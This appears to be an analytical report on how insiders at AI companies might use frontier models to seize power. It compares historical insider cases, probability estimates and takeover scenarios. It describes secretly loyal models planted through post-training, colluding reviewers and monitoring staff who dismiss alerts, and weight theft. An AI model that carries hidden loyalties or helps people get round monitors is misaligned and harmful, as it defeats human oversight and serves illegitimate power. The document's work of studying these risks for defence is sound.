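| Who | Access | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terry Childs, San Francisco, 2008 | The only administrator passwords to the city's main computer network | To keep out managers he thought incompetent | The city regained control after 12 days, and he received a four-year sentence |
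| Edward Snowden, US National Security Agency, 2013 | A systems administrator's access to secret files | To let the public judge mass surveillance | Congress ended one large programme, and he lives in Russia |
| Linwei Ding, Google, 2022–2023 | Internal documents about AI supercomputers | To build a business in China | Theft conviction, which he is appealing, and a prison sentence of just under a year |
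| Unnamed staff at xAI, 2025 | Grok's system prompt | Unclear, though xAI said one of them had meant to help | xAI removed the instructions after users noticed |

Childs came closest to controlling an institution. The network carried most of the city's data, including payroll and police records, and nobody else could administer it. But he could only lock other people out of administering it. The network kept running without him, and he couldn't use it to make officials do anything. The police arrested him, and he gave Mayor Gavin Newsom the passwords from jail. An engineer who locked a frontier company out of its cluster would have more leverage, since each idle day would be very expensive, but he would be just as easy to arrest. His position would improve only if the AI could keep acting for him after his arrest.

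Snowden had far more influence. He gave a huge collection of secret documents to journalists, and two years later Congress stopped the NSA from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. But he relied on editors to print the material, judges to rule on the programme and legislators to vote for reform, and each of them could have ignored him. He gained no say over what the government did next. This was still a success in his terms, because he had wanted the public to decide. An insider who wanted to make such decisions alone would need a different kind of access.

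Ding acted for his own benefit. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 confidential pages from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023. They covered the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train large models. By early 2023 he was founding an AI company in China and acting as its chief executive while still working for Google. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that he told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products.

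He stole information about how Google built its supercomputers, but to build one he still needed chips, a data centre, a great deal of money and hundreds of colleagues who could make it work. He did not take a finished model, so he had no AI workers that might have replaced those colleagues. A thief with the weights of a frontier model would start much further ahead.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of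 one year minus one day. The US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Google detected the theft and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. By then, Ding had copied files for about a year. The judge found the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A more careful thief might have taken more, or never been prosecuted.

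Grok is the only one of these cases in which staff altered a model's behaviour. The first change, in February 2025, shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump from critical sources. An xAI co-founder said that an employee who had recently come from OpenAI had made it without asking anyone. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt and bypassed the normal review. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

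Whoever made these changes influenced a model that millions of people used, without building or stealing anything. Their influence was brief because it was obvious. In May, users noticed the odd answers within hours, and xAI only had to delete some text. The same slant would have been harder to spot and slower to remove if someone had put it into the weights through post-training. Both explanations come from xAI, which might rather blame a careless employee than its management, and the February instruction protected the company's owner. If the explanations are true, xAI had poor control over junior staff, but it may instead have blamed a "rogue employee" for a change that somebody senior wanted.

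In all four cases, somebody with more authority could revoke the access or arrest the person who had abused it, and that person could not stop them. Snowden escaped arrest only by living under the protection of another state. But the cases are weak evidence that lone employees can never gain lasting power. None of these people tried to rule anything or had AI that could do the work of an organisation. All four cases also became public, which an employee whose tampering succeeded would have tried to avoid.

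### What a team adds and what it costs

A team can combine kinds of access that the company has deliberately separated. A post-training researcher could prepare the examples that make a model loyal, an infrastructure engineer could find computers for the extra training, and a colleague in monitoring could mark the resulting alerts as harmless. Each would use only permissions he already had. Someone doing all three jobs alone would have to request access that his own job didn't require.

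Team members can also explain one another's behaviour. If a manager asks why a researcher ran a job at three in the morning, a colleague can claim to have requested it for an experiment, whereas a lone employee has nobody to back up his explanation. Prosecutors alleged in a 2024 indictment that even Ding had some cover of this kind, from a colleague who scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China.

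A small team's biggest advantage over a lone employee is that its members can approve each other's changes. Many companies require a second person to approve a sensitive change. Suppose a plot needs ten such changes, and an honest reviewer would independently object to each with probability 0.3. A lone employee would have about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of getting all ten approved, while two accomplices who review each other's work could approve them all.

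Much of that advantage disappears if the company chooses the reviewers at random. Say 20 colleagues can review a change and two of them are accomplices. The chance that a change passes is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.73, and the chance that all ten pass is 0.73¹⁰, or about 4%. The team would do only slightly better than the lone employee. Random assignment takes little effort, but it works badly for code that only a few people understand.

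Secrecy requirements can produce that situation. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies split the work on data filters among separate teams, so that no insider understands the whole system. They admit that this also concentrates power in the few researchers who do know the filtering pipeline. If a company follows RAND and lets only 20 people copy the weights, it has fewer potential thieves but also fewer people who could recognise a theft. The best protection is probably to keep the group with access small and have people outside it read the logs.

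The drawback of working as a team is that the plan is harder to keep secret. As the earlier calculation showed, even five fairly reliable people may fail to do so. A team of colleagues has no authority to make a nervous member stay, and it can't move him to another project without attracting attention. The team also has to decide whom a secretly loyal model will serve. A chief executive's accomplices already know the answer, but five engineers of equal rank would have to choose one of themselves, or trust the post-training specialist not to make the model loyal to himself.

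Still, technical teams can keep secrets for years. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a warning about power without accountability, but it also shows how engineers can hide a behaviour from testers. In about 2006, Volkswagen staff began to develop software that recognised when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and cut its pollution only then. The company eventually put such software in about 11 million vehicles. Inspectors who relied on a standard test didn't find it, and no member of the group exposed it. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after outside researchers had measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The engineers had the support of supervisors, which a rogue team at an AI company would lack, and their aim was to sell cars.

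### Whether automated research helps the team or its watchers

If AI did most of a company's research, a small team could become much more dangerous. Today, a frontier model depends on hundreds of specialists, and five people who wanted to make major changes to one would need help from departments they didn't control. AI agents could supply the missing expertise and work quickly, perhaps finishing a secret training project over a weekend, before colleagues had a chance to ask about it.

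Automation would also reduce the chance that someone notices a strange code change by accident. When people write and review most of the code, somebody may spot one while looking for something else. This is less likely if agents write the code, other agents review it and only a few people supervise them all. The remaining staff would also be harder to replace or question, because hardly anyone else would know how the system worked.

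The obvious objection is that AI also makes it cheaper to monitor people. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week, and people read very few of them. At five minutes each, reading them all would take more than 200 full-time staff. If a typical record ran to 10,000 tokens and a capable model cost $5 per million tokens, the model could read them all for $5,000 a week. It could also review every change to the training code and every access request, without the boredom or personal obligations that can affect human reviewers. If it passed on only the 100 most suspicious records, one person could check them in about a day.

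This objection is convincing against a lone employee in post-training, because a model he didn't control would review his work continuously. It is much weaker against a team that includes the people who run the monitoring, because they could change what the model looks for or decide which of the 100 records to dismiss. The team might also have corrupted the pipeline that produced the monitoring model. Cheaper monitoring helps the company most when the monitors answer to somebody outside the research organisation and use a model from a different developer.

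A company has an immediate commercial reason to automate research and a weaker one to pay for monitoring that slows researchers down, so monitoring may lag behind automation. Even a few months' lag may give a team enough time to plant a loyalty in a model, and that loyalty could carry over into later models even if the company monitors them properly.

### What they would still lack

If a team or a lone employee steals a model or makes one secretly loyal to them, they have done the hardest technical part, but they are still far from seizing power.

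Someone who stole a model's weights would first need computers to run it. RAND notes that the thief would also need to know the model's architecture, or internal structure, but many engineers know that from memory. Computers are harder to hide. Under the earlier assumptions about an expert-level model, one advanced chip could run about 40 copies. Renting 100 chips at $2.50 an hour each would therefore let the thief run 4,000 copies for about $2.2 million a year. That is enough to do great damage, given how cheaply GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. But by 2030 the company might have a million times as many chips as the thief, and it could use them to search for the thief.

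The thief would also be short of time. His copy would not improve after he took it, while the company and its competitors kept releasing better models. Even Anthropic expected its lead with Claude Mythos Preview to last a year at most. To keep up, he would have to train a successor, which takes far more computers than running a copy.

Plotters who rely on a secretly loyal model have a different problem with time. The company supplies the computers and improves the model, but the plotters have to wait for important institutions to adopt it. If an army took two years to approve a model for sensitive work, and the company released a new one every four months, the loyalty would have to survive six changes of model before it was useful. The plotters would have to keep their jobs, their access and their secret for all that time, and a reorganisation or redundancy could ruin the plan.

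Tampering with a model has its greatest advantage over stealing one when the model is deployed. No ministry would knowingly install a model from a thief, but a tampered model would come from the company itself, with its name, contract and test results. However, an engineer who made a model loyal to himself couldn't choose its customers, and the company might sell it mostly to businesses that were no use to him, such as advertising agencies. A chief executive could steer it towards institutions useful for seizing power.

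Even with a loyal model in the right places, an unknown engineer would have no accepted claim to give orders. Officers tend to back the side they expect to win, and few would expect that to be an engineer they had never heard of. He could try to stay hidden and have the model influence a president or general who did have such a claim, and he might shape many decisions that way. But he could not explain himself if the model misread his wishes, or openly defend his position if the president switched to another supplier.

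## Which combinations of actor, aim and route analysts find plausible

By far the most studied combination is a chief executive who gives his company's models a secret loyalty and uses them to take over a government. Analysts' work on the other insiders is patchy. In the table, P marks a cell based on published analysis, and I marks an inference from comparable cases or from the insider's position. "Likeliest" means the most likely of an insider's own options, not that he will probably try any of them.

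| Insider | Likeliest aim | Likeliest route | Access already held | Access still needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Control of a government (P) | A secret loyalty that spreads from the company's models into armies and ministries (P) | Authority over staff, computers and releases (P) | AI that can replace the engineers he would otherwise have to trust (P) | His own government (P) |
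| Founders acting together | Lasting control of a dominant company (I) | A company so rich that its government depends on it (I) | Shareholders' votes and senior posts (P) | Directors who don't interfere (I) | Distrust of one another (I) |
| Board faction | Control of the company (I) | A new chief executive who commands an AI workforce (I) | Power to dismiss the old one (P) | A majority, and AI workers that obey whoever holds the office (I) | Staff who refuse to work for the replacement (I) |
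| Small technical team | Influence over what the models value (I) | A secret loyalty planted in post-training (P) | Training data, code and weights (P) | Models in important institutions (I) | A colleague or monitor who notices (I) |
| Lone employee | Money, or service to a foreign state (P) | Stealing a model or poisoning its data (P) | One narrow part of the company's systems (P) | Computers to run a stolen copy (P) | Security staff and the police (I) |

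Nine of the 13 cells marked P are in the top and bottom rows. The bottom row is well covered because security researchers study theft and sabotage, but thieves and spies rarely want to rule. For instance, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI then arrested. The entries in the three middle rows are mostly educated guesses.

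### Probabilities for the main routes

The fullest set of estimates is in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous article in Forethought's newsletter. The author estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend.

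Most of the 23% comes from routes in which a head of government takes part. The author gives the most weight to two of these. In one, an autocratic ruler's country gets ahead of the democracies in AI, and in the other, the leader of a democracy forms an alliance with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%. The author thinks this figure is fairly low mainly because officials in the company's own government could notice its growing power and would be able to stop it.

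Insiders also matter outside those 8 percentage points, because a head of government who wants an alliance with a company needs a partner inside it. If the routes don't overlap, the chance that an insider ends up among the winners is between 8% and 23%.

The numbers are judgements with wide ranges. The post by nonplus combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can show that a total is inconsistent with its parts, but it can't show whether a government would stop a company.

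The estimate for company leaders depends heavily on how likely the government is to stop them. If there is a 32% chance that some company leader would succeed without government interference, and a 75% chance that the government would stop him, the overall chance of success is 0.32 × 0.25, or 8%. With only a 50% chance that the government would stop him, it is 16%.

### Turning 8% into an unconditional figure

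The 8% applies only if both assumptions hold. To get an overall probability, a reader has to multiply it by the chance that they do. Someone who gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century, and thinks people would then have a 60% chance of solving alignment, would calculate 0.08 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 3.8%. Other beliefs give other results:

| Chance of superintelligence this century | Chance of solving alignment if it arrives | Company leader alone | Fewer than 25 people, by any route |
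|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 80% | 60% | 3.8% | 11.0% |
| 90% | 70% | 5.0% | 14.5% |

These figures leave out power grabs that happen even if an assumption fails. For example, a chief executive might take lasting control with AI well short of superintelligence. In the middle row, the chance that superintelligence fails to arrive is 20%. If a company leader had a 5% chance of taking control in that case, the total would rise by one percentage point, to 4.8%.

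### How a lead of a few months could become a vast gap

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) is less confident that a government could stop a company. She observes that people increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already rely on it to find and patch flaws that other AI systems can discover. Auditors may come to need it against fraud, and police forces against drones that can hunt people down. Eventually every army would depend on AI to defend it against other countries' AI. These defenses work only while the defender's AI is roughly as good as the attacker's.

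When she wrote in June 2026, Cotra saw the leading companies as within a few months of each other. She argues that the same few months would mean much more once AI greatly speeded up AI research. Suppose one company reaches the point where AI can match its human researchers, and its competitor reaches that point three months later. If each company's progress then speeds up by the same factor, the gap in capability between them depends on that factor:

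| Speed of progress compared with before | Gap between the companies, in ordinary progress | Time to make five years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 30 months |
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| 50 times | 12.5 years | 5 weeks |

For scale, OpenAI released the first version of ChatGPT only four years before December 2026.

Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with a few months' lead at that point would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'. The police and the army might then have no defence against the company's AI except that same AI. If the company had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, she writes, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole US government. The company could also keep its best AI for itself, and might then use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

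She says that this depends heavily on how quickly AI improves after it matches human researchers, and nobody has seen speed-ups like those in the bottom two rows. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed corresponds to the top row. Competitors could also narrow the gap by hiring the leader's staff or copying its ideas, and faster thinking can't make a chip factory open sooner. But even with only a tenfold speed-up, a government would have months to respond to changes that used to take years.

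### How close the companies are now

By late 2026 the best public models were nearly level. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, an index that combines many tests, and was three points behind it on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. That gap is small, since Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored nine points more than its predecessor. According to Artificial Analysis, Carbon took first place on 28 October 2026. It lost that place to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released 12 days later.

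This makes it very unlikely that any company could overpower a government in December 2026. It doesn't refute Cotra, because she starts with closely matched companies and asks what happens when research speeds up.

Public rankings also omit models that only staff can use. Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model 15 weeks before the public did, so two companies that look level in the rankings may be months apart. Cotra's first remedy is to make companies offer for sale any model they use themselves. Outsiders would then have the same AI as the company, and a government could use it to defend itself. But criminals might buy it too, which is roughly why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview.

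Her second remedy is to require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train them otherwise. Somebody outside the company would have to verify both. She also considers keeping several companies about equally advanced, but a tighter race leaves each of them less time for safety work, and nobody could control the balance precisely. One of her readers suggested preventing companies from building AI that matches human researchers, which would avoid these trade-offs if governments could enforce it.

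### What a government would notice

Governments would find some routes to power easier to detect than others. Officials would almost certainly notice a company outgrowing the rest of the economy, because it would need power stations, factories and a great deal of land. But an AI system with a secret loyalty would look to them like a good product. The government is therefore a strong obstacle to the economic route and a much weaker one to secret loyalties, which analysts consider the most likely route for a chief executive.

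In 2026 the US government still learned about new models largely through voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), from the legal publication Lawfare. The framework would not give officials access to a company's best model if the company never released it.

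The accord that company executives and President Trump signed in September would do little to constrain a chief executive with a friendly board. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing sanctions.

The government has begun to build some capacity of its own. Hashim and Irwin report that a body called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October. It commissioned a report on the risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models, and asked one official to set up a system for reporting incidents. The subject of control might include secret loyalties, but none of these subjects obviously includes a takeover by a company's leaders.

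Such a system would help, because even serious incidents can take months to emerge. Görgen recounts that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, in the middle of the year. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion at the time and confirmed it only in late September. Officials therefore can't count on the company to notice what a chief executive does with an internal model.

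### What a government could do in time

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how quickly the US government can act. The Commerce Department issued it under existing export control law on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic complied without any military force being used, and both models stayed withdrawn until 1 July.

The order is weak evidence of what would happen if a chief executive resisted. Anthropic was not trying to seize power, and its models could not have protected it from the police. The order also came more than 15 weeks after the company's staff began using a model of that class. If research were moving ten times faster, almost three years of progress at the ordinary pace would happen in those 15 weeks.

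One of Forethought's scenarios describes a government that acts too late. A company automates its own research, replaces all its employees, earns trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. The government sees a monopoly and tries to break it up. The chief executive then orders his robots to build a swarm of tiny drones to neutralise key military and government officials, and declares himself acting head of state. The government had a lawful way to reduce the company's power, but would have needed to use it before the company had the factories, when the company might have broken no law and would have been paying a lot of tax.

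The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is more relevant to whether an army would let itself depend on one company. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

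That argument from the Pentagon resembles the worry about secret loyalties, and a disloyal model would be most useful against the Pentagon itself. If the Pentagon takes the argument seriously, it will probably want several suppliers, which would make it harder for any company to reach the position Cotra fears. But the Pentagon was able to shun Anthropic because competitors had models almost as good. If one company were years ahead, refusing its AI might leave the military with weaker systems than the enemy's.

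The case also helps explain why some analysts fear governments more than companies. Anthropic was trying to limit what officials could do with AI, and the officials punished it. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case.

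In 2026 the government could act quickly and had other suppliers, but it might not keep either advantage if research became much faster. Mowshowitz thinks that AI capable of overthrowing governments might or might not arrive within a year. Officials who wait for clear evidence that a company is dangerous could have very little time left to use their powers.

### A government that takes control first

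A reader called Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation of the AI companies was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch could then decide which goals frontier models should have and when companies may release them. This also worried Linch, because it would concentrate power in the government.

The government has moved some way in that direction. It forced Anthropic to withdraw its models and asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI agreed to do. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. This is still far from nationalisation, because the companies keep their staff and weights and make most of their own decisions.

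Nationalisation wouldn't necessarily remove the danger from insiders either. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the US government combines all frontier AI development in a single project in 2030 and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Reeves gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he has those systems make every later model secretly loyal to him. Outside organisations test the models but don't detect the loyalty, because the project is far ahead of every competitor. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

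Reeves holds a government post, but he has about the same access as a chief executive and fewer competitors who could expose him. Forethought says government centralisation could give one project a lead of many years. It recommends against a single project unless other dangers make it necessary, and wants legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee any project that goes ahead. So if Linch is right, a company would be less likely to overpower the government, but the project's director might become the most dangerous insider in the country.

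### Alliances with a head of government

The government of a company's home country is an obstacle only if its leaders want to stop the company. A president allied with the chief executive could order officials to leave the company alone and give its models to the army. The president would bring lawful command of the armed forces, which no company insider has, and the chief executive would bring the models and people who can change them. This helps explain why nonplus ranks such an alliance as one of the two largest routes.

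AI could be especially useful to a president. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations still constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those constraints. A president who wanted to enforce a law against thousands of opponents has always needed thousands of officials to read files and write letters, but with AI workers he would need very few. He would still have to deal with the courts, though he might try to ignore them.

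Some of the usual protections would fail against an alliance. Forethought recommends contracts that let the company and the government each veto especially dangerous uses of AI. That works when each side distrusts the other, but conspirators on both sides would agree not to use their vetoes. Forethought's proposal to share information about internal models with legislators from every major party would help more, because at least one of those parties would have a reason to object.

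The two might later turn on each other. But if they had already removed the other checks, one of them would end up with all the power, and everyone else would be no better off.

### Why analysts rank the actors differently

People who mainly fear a deliberate power grab disagree about who would attempt it. Some worry most about the chief executive of an AI company taking over the world, and others about a head of state. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because analysts are answering different questions:

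| Analyst | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Who could use advanced AI to stage a coup? | Leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials |
| nonplus | Which small group might end up controlling humanity's future? | Most of the risk involves a head of government |
| Cotra | Could the leading company overpower its government? | Plausibly, if AI research speeds up enough |
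| AI Futures Project | Will a chief executive use AI to become dictator? | Between 2% and 20%, if AI itself doesn't take over |
| Banerjee and Aarne | Who might tamper with a frontier model? | Nation-states are likelier than insiders |

Forethought does not rank its three groups overall. It thinks the danger of secret loyalties is greatest from leaders of AI projects, and that heads of state are well placed to demand military systems that openly obey them. Leaders of AI projects carry out two of the report's five imagined takeovers, heads of state carry out two, and military officers carry out one.

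In nonplus's view, one of the two largest routes is for an autocracy to overtake the democracies in AI. This needn't involve a coup, because the ruler already controls his state, so someone who asks only about coups would leave it out. Including it raises the share of the total risk that comes from heads of government, but doesn't reduce the risk from any company chief executive.

Which route most deserves study also depends on how many people would end up in power. The 23% estimate covers only groups of fewer than 25 people, so it excludes a world run by 300 wealthy shareholders. Some analysts worry about groups of hundreds or thousands, which gives them more reason to study the economic path, since it could enrich a whole class of owners. It is hard to see how one person would end up in charge without a deliberate power grab, so analysts who worry about one-person rule have more reason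 to study that route.

Analysts also differ on how long the power must last. A chief executive who held a capital city for a week before the army removed him would have staged a coup, but he would not have achieved the entrenched concentration of power that concerns Stead and Hobbs.

Security researchers ask only about tampering with models, which a person can do without wanting to seize power. A foreign state, for example, may only want to sabotage a competitor's AI. Banerjee and Aarne's ranking is therefore compatible with the view that a chief executive is the insider most likely to seize power. It is also compatible with the low figure for company leaders acting alone, which reflects both how many might try and how hard it would be for them to succeed.

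### Combinations that analysts have hardly examined

Analysts have paid almost no attention to the possibility that a board faction could seize power. Forethought treats boards as a protection. It wants them to be strong and independent, with the same AI for planning and strategy as the chief executive, and it wants models to refuse to help executives undermine the board's oversight. These precautions make sense against a chief executive, but all of them would strengthen a faction that had won a board majority. Training a model to respect the board leaves open how it should respond if four of seven directors lawfully dismissed the executives outside their faction and then gave an order that was legal but alarming.

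Analysts have given founder coalitions only slightly more attention. The AI Futures team says its estimates would be higher if they included small groups, but does not say by how much. Seven founders would fit within the limit of 25 people. The size of the increase matters because founders who act together have fewer colleagues to deceive than a chief executive acting alone, but more partners who might betray them.

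Analysts have studied small technical teams mainly as thieves, saboteurs or a chief executive's helpers. Forethought mentions that a model's secret loyalty might serve a senior employee, but doesn't develop a scenario. If a chief executive ordered an engineer to make a model secretly loyal to the chief executive, the engineer might make it loyal to himself instead. The chief executive might not find out until he tried to use the model, and he could hardly complain to the board without revealing his own order.

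The research also has a gap on insiders at companies in autocracies. Forethought says its account of the danger applies to any political system, but its detailed remedies are for democracies. A chief executive in an autocracy would face no independent court or free press that could expose him, but the government could imprison him on suspicion alone, so he might be more likely to help the ruler than to try to replace him. To estimate the chance that an autocracy's AI lead puts a few people in control, analysts would need to know which he would do.
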